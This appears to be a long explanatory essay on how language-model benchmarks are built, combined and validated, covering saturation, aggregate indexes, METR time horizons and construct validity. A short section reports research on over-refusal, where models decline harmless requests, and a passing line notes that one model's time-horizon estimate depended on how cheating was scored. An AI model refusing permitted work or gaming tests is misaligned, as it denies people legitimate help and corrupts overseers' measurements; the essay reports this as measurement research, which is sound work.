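The ImageNet result doesn't necessarily apply to language models. The image classifiers that Hardt discusses mostly learned from the same training set, while language models learn from different collections of text, so some may have trained much more on the tested task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from leakage. A developer does nothing wrong by training a model on many maths problems before a maths test, as long as none come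 from the test itself. But that model may then outscore another that would have done better with the same training.

To test a remedy, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. Without this step, even benchmarks for similar skills produced contradictory rankings. According to Paper Notes' summary of the paper, the extra training raised the average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs on average before the extra training and 88% afterwards.

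*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found the same pattern with a method that needs only one example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining test questions. Before the extra training, models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths word problems. Afterwards, the two rankings were much closer.

For language models, then, the evidence supports Hardt's claim about rankings only when the models have had similar preparation. This evidence also differs in kind from the ImageNet study's, because it comes from comparing one benchmark with another instead of old items with new ones.

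Equal preparation also means that the scores compare how models would perform after the same training, rather than how they perform now. A company that plans to train a model on its own data may want that comparison, but one that will use the model as sold needs the ordinary scores. Outsiders often can't train a closed commercial model anyway. Hardt adds that the earlier stability of model rankings does not extend to rankings that combine many tasks, which the next section covers.

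### When the top scores bunch together

Even a clean benchmark with correct keys becomes less useful for comparisons as models approach its maximum score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models have nearly reached its apparent ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. They studied 60 text benchmarks and calculated an index for each:

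R = (best score − fifth-best score) / SE of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between first and fifth grows relative to the standard error. A benchmark counted as saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 reached that level.

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 94% on 1,000 items. Their formula treats the test as if it had about 32 items and gives a saturation index of 0.88, which is high, whereas the ordinary standard error would give 0.01, which is low. When they used the ordinary standard error on the real data, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five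 saturation categories. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends heavily on which standard error is used, while the finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others depends on it less.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant, but age was still one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed many factors together. The other was the number of items, although larger benchmarks get a lower index partly because of how the formula works. Age could matter because developers keep optimising for the same test, or because older tests suited weaker models and have become easy, but the study can't separate these explanations.

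Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, and took this as evidence against relying on secrecy. But only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to show much either way. Private benchmarks can also saturate because models get better, which hiding the questions isn't meant to prevent.

Saturation probably reflects mastery of a skill when models all score close to 100% on sound items that cover it well. The index doesn't establish mastery, because it uses the best observed score in place of the benchmark's ceiling, so five models stuck at 40% would also get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and it may end when a better kind of model arrives. Flawed items can produce a similar plateau, which newer models may then get past by memorizing the expected answers.

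### Correcting a benchmark or keeping it private

Faulty items can be corrected, but this takes a lot of expert work. The SWE-bench Verified audit needed at least 828 expert reviews, and the SWE-bench Pro audit needed another 1,430. AI agents can now do some of this work, though they found fewer problems than the engineers did. If reviewers check only the items that leading models fail, the corrections will mostly raise those models' scores and leave lenient tests in place.

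A corrected benchmark is in effect a new test, so earlier models have to be run again before their scores can be compared with those of newer models. Epoch AI has done this for a selection of notable models. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regularly replacing the items as a defence against saturation, but this also requires rerunning the earlier models each time.

Keeping the items private makes leaks less likely but also leaves fewer people able to find mistakes. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, and outsiders couldn't have checked the rest. Checking a small public sample can still reveal a high error rate. If 42% of all the problems had errors, the chance that 12 chosen at random would all be free of errors is about 0.15%. But checking a FrontierMath problem can take an expert many hours, and the published problems have to be representative of the hidden ones.

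Some developers may also have access to a private benchmark's questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Even without such an arrangement, a developer receives the questions when its servers run the model being tested, so their secrecy depends on how the developer handles that data.

In sequestered testing, an independent body holds the test items and runs the tests itself. NIST has tested face recognition software this way for years, running developers' programs on images the developers never see. For a language model, full protection would require running it on computers the developer can't monitor. Developers may be reluctant to hand over a valuable model, and they can't easily challenge a wrong answer key they aren't allowed to read. The public also has to trust the testing body's grading. Developers can still train on similar tasks, so secrecy doesn't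 remove differences in preparation.

The testing body could recover some of the lost transparency by having outside experts check a random sample of items in confidence, publishing the error rate, and releasing old items once it stops using them. If the experts checked 100 items and found six wrong keys, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate would run from about 3% to 12.5%. Readers would then know that a system with perfect answers might score anywhere from 87.5% to 97%.

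## What is lost when many results become one number?

Someone has to decide how to combine the results of two benchmarks, even when every item in both is sound. Suppose model A scores 90 on one test and 50 on another, while model B scores 72 and 66. With equal weights, A leads 70 to 69, but if the second test counts for 60% of the total, B leads 68.4 to 66.

With weight w on the first test, the total is

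total = w × first score + (1 − w) × second score

and A leads whenever w is above about 47%. More items can't settle whether that is the right weight. Both scores could be exact, and the order would still depend on how much each skill matters to the reader. A publisher who weights every test equally has made that judgement too, perhaps without noticing.

The weights are only one of the choices. The table shows what several common methods do with the same four scores.

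| Method | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 70.0 | 69.0 | A |
| Average, weights of 40% and 60% | 66.0 | 68.4 | B |
| Geometric mean | 67.1 | 68.9 | B |
| Equal weights, second test corrected for guessing | 61.7 | 63.3 | B |
| Average log-odds of success | 1.10 | 0.80 | A |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. Equal proportional gains raise it by the same amount, so raising one score from 50 to 55 has the same effect as raising the other from 90 to 99. A low score therefore lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average, which suits a buyer who can't tolerate a serious weakness.

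However, a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 mostly small models on eight benchmarks. Six of them scored zero on AIME, the mathematics competition. One of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 86% on easier mathematics and 92% on a test of long documents. A geometric mean would have given it zero, the same as Minerva-7B, which averaged 21% across all eight benchmarks.

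### Putting scores on the same scale

In an average of raw percentages, the tests on which models differ most have the most influence. Scores in the Italian comparison ran from 0% to 82% on AIME but only from 22.5% to 68.5% on tool use. With equal weights, the gap between the best and worst scores therefore moved the total almost twice as far on AIME as on tool use. Two of the eight benchmarks were about mathematics, so equal weights gave that subject a quarter of the total.

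Dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation evens out the tests' influence on the total. But a model's total then depends on which other models are in the comparison, and when the models nearly tie on a test, the division can turn small chance differences into large ones.

Correcting for guessing also rescales scores. If the second test in the example has four options per question, guessing earns 25%. Moving that point to zero turns A's 50 into 33.3 and B's 66 into 54.7, which puts B ahead. Log-odds, the log(P/(1 − P)) of item response theory, favor A here because they give a lot of weight to its 90. Going from 72% to 90% removes almost two thirds of the errors.

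Ranks avoid the problem of scale, since only the order on each test counts. But they ignore the size of each lead, and a third model's scores can change which of the first two ranks higher. Suppose a weak model, C, scores 80 and 40. It comes between A and B on the first test and last on the second, so A's average rank is 1.5 and B's is 2. If C, still a weak model, scores 60 and 60 instead, B's average rank is 1.5 and A's is 2, even though A's and B's scores are the same as before.

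The same thing can happen in elections. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that a third candidate should not affect the order of the other two. Arrow's result helps explain Hardt's warning that rankings over many tasks are less stable than rankings on a single task.

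Sassella and colleagues combined their results by average score and by average rank. Google's gemma-3-12b led Ministral-3-8B on average score, 73% to 71%, while Ministral led on average rank, 5.0 to 5.1, where lower is better. Neither lead was larger than the published standard errors, so it is fair to call the models nearly tied overall, but their results on individual tasks differed greatly. Ministral was among the best at Italian and long documents but scored only 53% on coding, where gemma scored 82%.

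Averaging can also combine tests that reward opposite behaviour. The tool-use benchmark in the same study has four equally weighted categories. In three of them a model has to call the right software tools, while the fourth consists largely of cases where it should call none. Minerva-7B scored 0% in the first three and 99.9% in the fourth, because a model that almost never manages to call a tool passes nearly every test that requires it not to. Its average of 25.0% put it above two models that sometimes called tools correctly. Sassella and colleagues advise treating the 99.9% as an outlier, but the average still includes it.

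### One model in 148 subjects

A single benchmark can hide differences just as large. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is built from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations and covers 148 subjects, from pharmacology to railway engineering. The model Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.19% across all 253,674 usable questions, with a confidence interval only 0.3 points wide.

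The same model scored 97% to 98% in clinical medicine and 43% to 50% in a group of law subjects that included tax law and civil procedure. A hospital relying on the overall score of 82% would underestimate the model's performance in clinical medicine, while a law firm would overestimate its performance in those law subjects.

Some of the gap comes from unfinished answers, which were scored as wrong. The harness could extract an answer to only 64% to 75% of the law questions. If a subject's score was 47% and 70% of its answers were readable, the model got about 67% of the readable ones right, still some 30 points below its results in medicine. A higher reasoning limit might not help much. In a trial on one law subject, doubling the limit recovered 130 answers but lost 103 others.

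The total also depends on whether questions or subjects get equal weight. Medicine has many more questions than most subjects, and the model does well on them. When Huang and colleagues reweighted the results so that most subjects counted about equally, the score fell two points, to 80.1%. That drop is about seven times the width of the confidence interval.

### HARMONY and its limits

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY to show how well an average represents the parts of a benchmark. It starts by dividing the items into k groups, or subdomains. If subdomain i holds a share wᵢ of the items and the model's accuracy there is aᵢ, the calculation first measures how close aᵢ is to the overall accuracy μ:

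Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

A subdomain at exactly the average gets a K of 1, and one far from it gets a K near 0. The bandwidth b sets what counts as far. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of two points. Each subdomain then gets a share of the total that reflects both its size and its closeness to the average:

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

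HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −(1/log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If accuracies on four subdomains of equal size are 90%, 85%, 75% and 50%, the average is 75% and b is 11.1 points. The third subdomain gets 62% of the total and the fourth gets less than half a percent, which gives a HARMONY of 0.65. If all four accuracies were 75%, HARMONY would be 1.

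The method finds the subdomains by grouping questions to which a model responds with similar probabilities over possible words. Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed items that closely resembled others, up to half of the items in the least harmonious benchmarks, and measured accuracy again. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on general topics, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, and the shift was often statistically significant. The pattern held when they removed the same share of items from every benchmark.

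Qwen3-8B's average on BoolQ is informative because its accuracy varies little by subdomain. It scored 86.6% overall and between 84.5% and 88.7% in each of ten subdomains, so changing the mix of subdomains could not move the total by more than about two points. Accuracy on PubMedQA depends much more on which kinds of question are common in it. The accuracy after pruning is not necessarily the right one, though, since a hospital's questions may resemble neither the original mix nor the pruned one.

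A low HARMONY value is a useful warning sign, but a high value doesn't guarantee that accuracy is similar across subdomains. Because b grows with the spread of the accuracies, halving every gap in the worked example leaves the result at 0.65. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a weak subdomain 25 points below average from one 12.5 points below. With two subdomains of equal size, both are always the same distance from the average, so HARMONY is a perfect 1 whatever the scores, even for model A's 90 and 50.

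The result also depends on how the items are grouped. Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the analysis with fixed groups based on the text of the questions. The two versions correlated strongly (0.90), but individual values differed by 0.109 on average, about the same as the difference they report between college biology (0.85) and college physics (0.75) for the Qwen3 models.

Detailed breakdowns can leave very few items in each part. In college physics, Qwen3-4B scored 11 points lower overall than the larger Qwen3-14B but beat it in special relativity, by 71.4% to 57.1% (10 right answers against 8, out of 14), and in electromagnetism, by 83.3% to 66.7% (5 against 4, out of 6). The smaller model may have real strengths in these topics, but a combined lead of three questions is poor evidence for them, and partial pooling would shrink both leads.

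### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis publishes the weights for its Intelligence Index. It says the index gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The tests are mostly text and entirely or mainly in English, so excellent Italian adds almost nothing to a model's score. The company measures multilingual performance, speech and visual reasoning separately.

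Giving each of the four categories a quarter of the total is easy to understand, but it is hard to say whose needs those weights reflect. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall on version 5.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for the general category, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, but its score would be twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work.

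Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each capability appears in a field's real tasks. In the index for finance and accounting, long tasks that involve planning and tools count for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. This is a better starting point for an accountant than four equal weights, though frequency isn't the same as importance. A mistake in a rare task, such as signing off an audit, may do more harm than mistakes in a hundred routine ones.

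Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its main index. In June 2026, it upgraded three of them, removed one and moved weight towards tasks in which a model acts as an agent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 4 September it dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and added two tests, one of them private. It also gave more weight to tests with hidden items to make the index harder to game, so a test's weight in that version partly reflects how well its items are protected, not only how much the skill matters.

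Version 4.3 then replaced one coding test with a harder edition and added a test of workflow automation. Artificial Analysis reported GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53. Version 5.0 used another set of tests and weights.

These updates keep the index useful for comparing the newest models, but scores from before an update can't be compared directly with scores from after it. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test that makes up a tenth of the index, and 45% on the harder test that replaces it. Its total falls by five points although the model hasn't changed. As with a corrected benchmark, the publisher has to run older models again before readers can compare them with newer ones.

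Even within a version, recalculating the total can give a slightly different result, because the rating from head-to-head comparisons changes as new models enter. Raschka notes that the company freezes this rating for the official total, while the published rating can keep changing.

### A scale fitted across benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, was designed for comparisons over years, when no single benchmark stays useful throughout. It applies the idea of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

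score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The fit uses whatever scores are available, so nobody has to run every model on every test.

Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has difficulty 0. An old model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 73%, which corresponds to a capability of 1. A middle model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 3. It also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. The old and new models have no test in common, but the middle model links them, and the scale places them three units apart.

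An error in any score in the chain can distort the comparison. If the middle model had trained on the hard benchmark's answers, its score there would be too high, so the benchmark would look too easy and the new model's capability would be underestimated. Scores from different harnesses can distort the scale in the same way. Using many overlapping models and benchmarks reduces the effect of one bad result, but it doesn't remove a bias that many results share.

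No one sets weights by hand in this method, but some benchmarks still influence the result more than others. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply and counts for more. A benchmark that a model has almost completely solved or failed gives little information about that model's exact position on the scale. The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included, so if most of them involve mathematics and coding, it will mainly reflect those skills.

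The formula also implies that a more capable model should do better on every benchmark. If model A beats model B on one test and loses on another, the formula still ranks them in a single order and treats any result that contradicts that order as error. Whether a single dimension describes AI systems well enough for this depends on what the benchmarks measure, which the next section discusses.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gap is therefore half the distance between those two models. It isn't ten percentage points on any test, and a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. New results also alter the fit, so a model's published value can change even if nobody tests that model again.

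### Measuring capability in hours

METR's time horizon expresses capability in a unit that people already understand. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β × log₂(h/t)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the fitted chance is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and the model may still fail some tasks shorter than h.

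The 50% level is statistically convenient because the data usually determine the middle of the curve better than its ends. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In its original 2025 study, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes. The last figure is an extrapolation and may be badly wrong, but it shows that a long 50% horizon is weak evidence that a model can work dependably.

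The choice of level can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model has a 50% horizon of only 12 hours but a steeper curve, with a β of 0.9. Its 80% horizon is 4.1 hours, longer than the first model's. A reader who sees only the 50% figures would choose the less dependable model for a task of three or four hours.

METR's tasks are too easy to measure the strongest recent models precisely. Its interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is more than six times the lower, a difference of 2.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 11 months of progress.

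The interval is wide because METR's collection includes few tasks that take people 16 hours or more. When a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest ones, and a few results there determine the estimate. This also helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's three estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how cheating was scored. Adding short tasks would barely narrow the interval, so METR needs more long ones, each of which takes days of a skilled person's time before any model attempts it.

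The assumption that human time is a good measure of difficulty for a model underlies these problems. Some tasks take people hours because they are tedious, and others because they require an idea. The first kind may be easy for a model and the second kind impossible. A horizon averages over the mixture of tasks in METR's collection, so a model's horizon for another kind of work could be much longer or shorter.

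### Why publish a total at all?

Totals reduce random error. If the errors in the separate tests are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is

SE² = Σ wᵢ² × SEᵢ²

If nine equally weighted tests each have a standard error of three points, and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of one point. A modest improvement that no single test could detect may therefore be clear in the average. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the tests share, such as those from a harness that suits one model.

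Totals also give developers fewer results to choose from. If a developer compares its model with an equally good one on nine independent tests, its model will lead on at least one of them 99.8% of the time. When an outside body fixes the tests and weights in advance, the developer can't choose which tests count. This is less effective when there are several indexes, because a developer can quote whichever one its model leads.

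Tracking long-term trends may require combining results from many tests. Huang and colleagues built a second benchmark, about everyday life in Taiwan, and chose its questions so that seven current models scored between 47% and 75%. About seven weeks later, the best model on the public leaderboard scored 91.6%. A single test like this would soon be too easy to measure further progress, but a linked scale can add new tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones.

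Combining tests that largely agree loses little. The two Taiwanese benchmarks ranked 107 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 overall and 0.89 among the top twenty. Almost any weighting of the two would produce a similar order.

The exceptions were the models that the second benchmark was designed to identify. A model with 4 billion parameters, tuned for Taiwan, scored 46.2% on questions about everyday life there, about the same as a general model with 70 billion parameters, but it scored 20 points lower than the larger model on the professional examinations. A total score weighted toward the examinations would rank the models well overall but would still lead a company away from the smaller model, even if the company needed only everyday local knowledge.

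Publishing a few more details with an aggregate score would let readers recover most of the lost information. The most important are the component scores, each with its number of items and an uncertainty interval. In its own tests, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and plots the score with a bar of one standard error either way. Huang and colleagues publish results for all 148 subjects, along with the share of answers their harness could read. The total should also come with its version and weights, because without them readers can't tell whether a change in the total comes from the model or the index.

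The publisher can also report how far the weights could move before the leader changed. For models A and B, the publisher would state that A leads as long as the first test counts for more than 47% of the total. If one model is ahead on every component, the publisher can report that no set of positive weights would reverse the order. In many close contests at the top of a leaderboard, a small change in the weights would change the leader, which is more useful for readers to know than the leader's name.

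Buyers with firm requirements may be better off without an average. A company that needs at least 60 on both tests should reject model A, whose 90 on the first can't make up for its 50 on the second. Model B meets both requirements, although its average is lower when the tests are weighted equally.

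## Do benchmarks measure the capabilities they are named after?

A company that requires a model to score at least 60% on a reasoning test assumes that the test measures reasoning. This assumption can be false even when every answer key is correct and the confidence interval is narrow. Reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly. A benchmark uses a set of tasks and a scoring rule in its place, and the benchmark's construct validity depends on how well the tasks and the rule represent the construct.

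GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model gives a short answer to each problem, which is scored by exact match with the key. The score doesn't show why an answer was right or wrong. A model may miss a problem because it reasoned badly, misread the story, made a multiplication error or wrote the answer in the wrong format, and it may get one right because it remembers the problem.

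### What would count as evidence?

Psychologists have long had trouble establishing whether tests of intelligence and personality measure what they are named after, and AI researchers have adopted their methods. One check is content coverage, or whether the test items include all the important parts of what the test is meant to measure. People take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore little evidence of how well a model handles large numbers.

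Other checks compare results across tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other constructs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks and a quiz on geography or history. If the two mathematics rankings correlate at 0.8 and each correlates at 0.4 with the quiz, the pattern suggests that the mathematics tests share something mathematical. If all three correlate at 0.8, the results give no evidence of a mathematical skill separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

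Researchers often measure this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if the tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. If two tests of five models differ only in who comes first and second, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

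A low correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure different things, because chance error also weakens agreement. Under the usual assumptions, for ordinary correlations between scores,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the tests' reliabilities, the same measure that Anand used for model judges. Two tests of exactly the same skill, each with a reliability of 0.7, would correlate at only 0.7.

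Prediction is the most demanding check. A reasoning score should help predict how a model will do on reasoning tasks that were not used to compute the score, including tasks outside any benchmark.

### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark creators provide this kind of evidence. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each one's target concept, tasks, scoring and claims.

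About 78% of the papers defined the concept they were testing. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Of all 445 benchmarks, roughly 41% had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. A contested definition is still better than none because it tells readers which version of the concept the score refers to.

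Just over half the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity. This requirement was easy to meet, since an argument that the design reflected what users want could count. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar concepts, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. The 53.4% therefore includes papers that made a case for their benchmark's validity, even if the case may be weak. A benchmark can also be valid even if its creators never discussed validity.

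The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark builders. Four address problems that affect any measurement: unrepresentative items, the limits of reused datasets, contamination and missing statistics. The other four concern the concept being measured. They are to define the concept and test its components separately, control for unrelated skills, analyse models' errors, and explain why the tasks and scoring rule represent the concept.

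Controlling for unrelated skills can be fairly simple. If a reasoning test requires answers in a strict data format, the evaluator can test formatting separately or let the model retry an answer the software can't read. If error analysis shows that most failures are formatting mistakes, the score partly measures formatting, and such controls are needed.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K and consider it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity from anyone who uses it as evidence of logical reasoning in general. GSM8K's creators wrote new problems, described the skills involved and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't count as bad reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest building the calculator into the benchmark by letting models answer with a mathematical expression, which the harness would evaluate.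 They also suggest measuring how much of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension.

### Do tests with the same label agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergence and discrimination directly. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal. Benchmark creators describe similar aims in different words, so the researchers gave related benchmarks a shared label. For example, they labeled both a benchmark for "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as tests of safety detection.

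They then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. Four of the eight were saturated. On the other four, the models' rankings bore little relation to those in HELM, an earlier large study, probably because of answer formatting.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models fairly consistently. Safety benchmarks often didn't, and many correlations between tests of refusal, safety detection or bias were close to zero or negative. Some of this scatter is noise. With 53 independent models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between about −0.27 and 0.27 in 95% of cases. The actual range is probably wider, because models from the same family aren't fully independent. But tests that measured the same thing well should still correlate far above that range.

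Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual items with the simplest form of item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the models' right and wrong answers and predicted them twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one. If separate abilities give much better predictions, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

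| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both capability, same label | 0.012 |
| Ethics and a capability | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both safety, same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge improved the predictions less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. In the rank correlations, most capability benchmarks also agreed about as well with benchmarks under other labels as with those under their own. Summarization was the exception. When a model leads on "reasoning" and trails on "knowledge", the difference may therefore come from the particular tests as much as from the two abilities.

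The published intervals around these gains are very narrow, often less than 0.002 wide. They come from resampling items, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of these 53 models.

A model scores well on a refusal benchmark by declining harmful requests, and on an over-refusal benchmark by not declining harmless ones. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, as researchers had expected when they created over-refusal tests. A safety average that included both could stay the same while a model became much more cautious.

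Some benchmarks agreed because of how they were built. On BBQ, a test of social bias, model rankings on the gender questions were more similar to rankings on the race questions than to rankings on another benchmark's gender questions. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When the researchers divided the formats only into those graded by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. Two tests graded by language models may therefore agree partly because their judges tend to rate the same models highly.

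### Safety scores that follow capability

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, shows how a test can measure something besides what it is named after. In one kind of item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that relies on a stereotype might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly.

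Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The first model's 20 mistakes are split evenly between answers that match a stereotype and answers that go against it, while the second model's mistakes all match the stereotype. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second model shows a consistent bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often publish accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

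They tested BBQ's label by comparing its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks to its average correlation with other bias benchmarks, ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). That result alone doesn't prove that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning. The bias benchmarks agree poorly with each other, so almost any test that depends on general ability might correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with them. The gym question is more persuasive because it shows how poor reasoning can lower the score. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had also grouped BBQ with reasoning tests in an earlier, separate analysis.

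The same comparison moved DecodingTrust-Fair, a fairness test, closer to the knowledge label. In this test, a model uses details such as age, race and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may predict larger gaps and score worse. By contrast, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench fitted its own label far better than any of the capability labels tried.

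In a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score, according to the summary by Desai and colleagues. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The 2026 results support this concern for some labels, including ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks sharing one of these labels correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so benchmark scores tended to fall as capability scores rose.

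A safety score can be useful even if it correlates with capability. Understanding an ethical dilemma takes some ability, and more capable models may really handle such questions better. But at a correlation of 0.8, the two scores share 64% of their variance (0.8²), so a buyer who already knows the capability score can learn only from the remaining 36%, part of which is noise. Comparing the same model before and after safety training, or comparing models of similar capability, would give a developer better evidence that the training worked.

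Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between tests as proof of bad design, because safety concepts may have several parts that needn't go together. They compare this with the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. A doctor needs all five, whether or not they correlate. This defence works for a total score that covers every part, but less well when a developer reports a test of one part under the name of the whole concept.

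The item-level method also assumes that each benchmark measures one ability, which may be false. The label comparisons don't control for general model ability. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will correlate even if the two skills are distinct.

### Is there one general ability?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's results on different mental tests tended to correlate positively, and proposed a general factor to explain it. A factor is a statistical dimension that nobody observes directly and that analysts infer from the correlations. In the simplest model, with scores put on a common scale,

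score on test j = λⱼ × g + a part specific to test j

where g is the general factor and λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly test j reflects it. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81.

A dominant factor is largely a restatement of high correlations. If p tests all correlate with each other at r, the strongest single dimension accounts for

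(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

of the total variance. For twelve tests correlating at 0.8, that is 82%.

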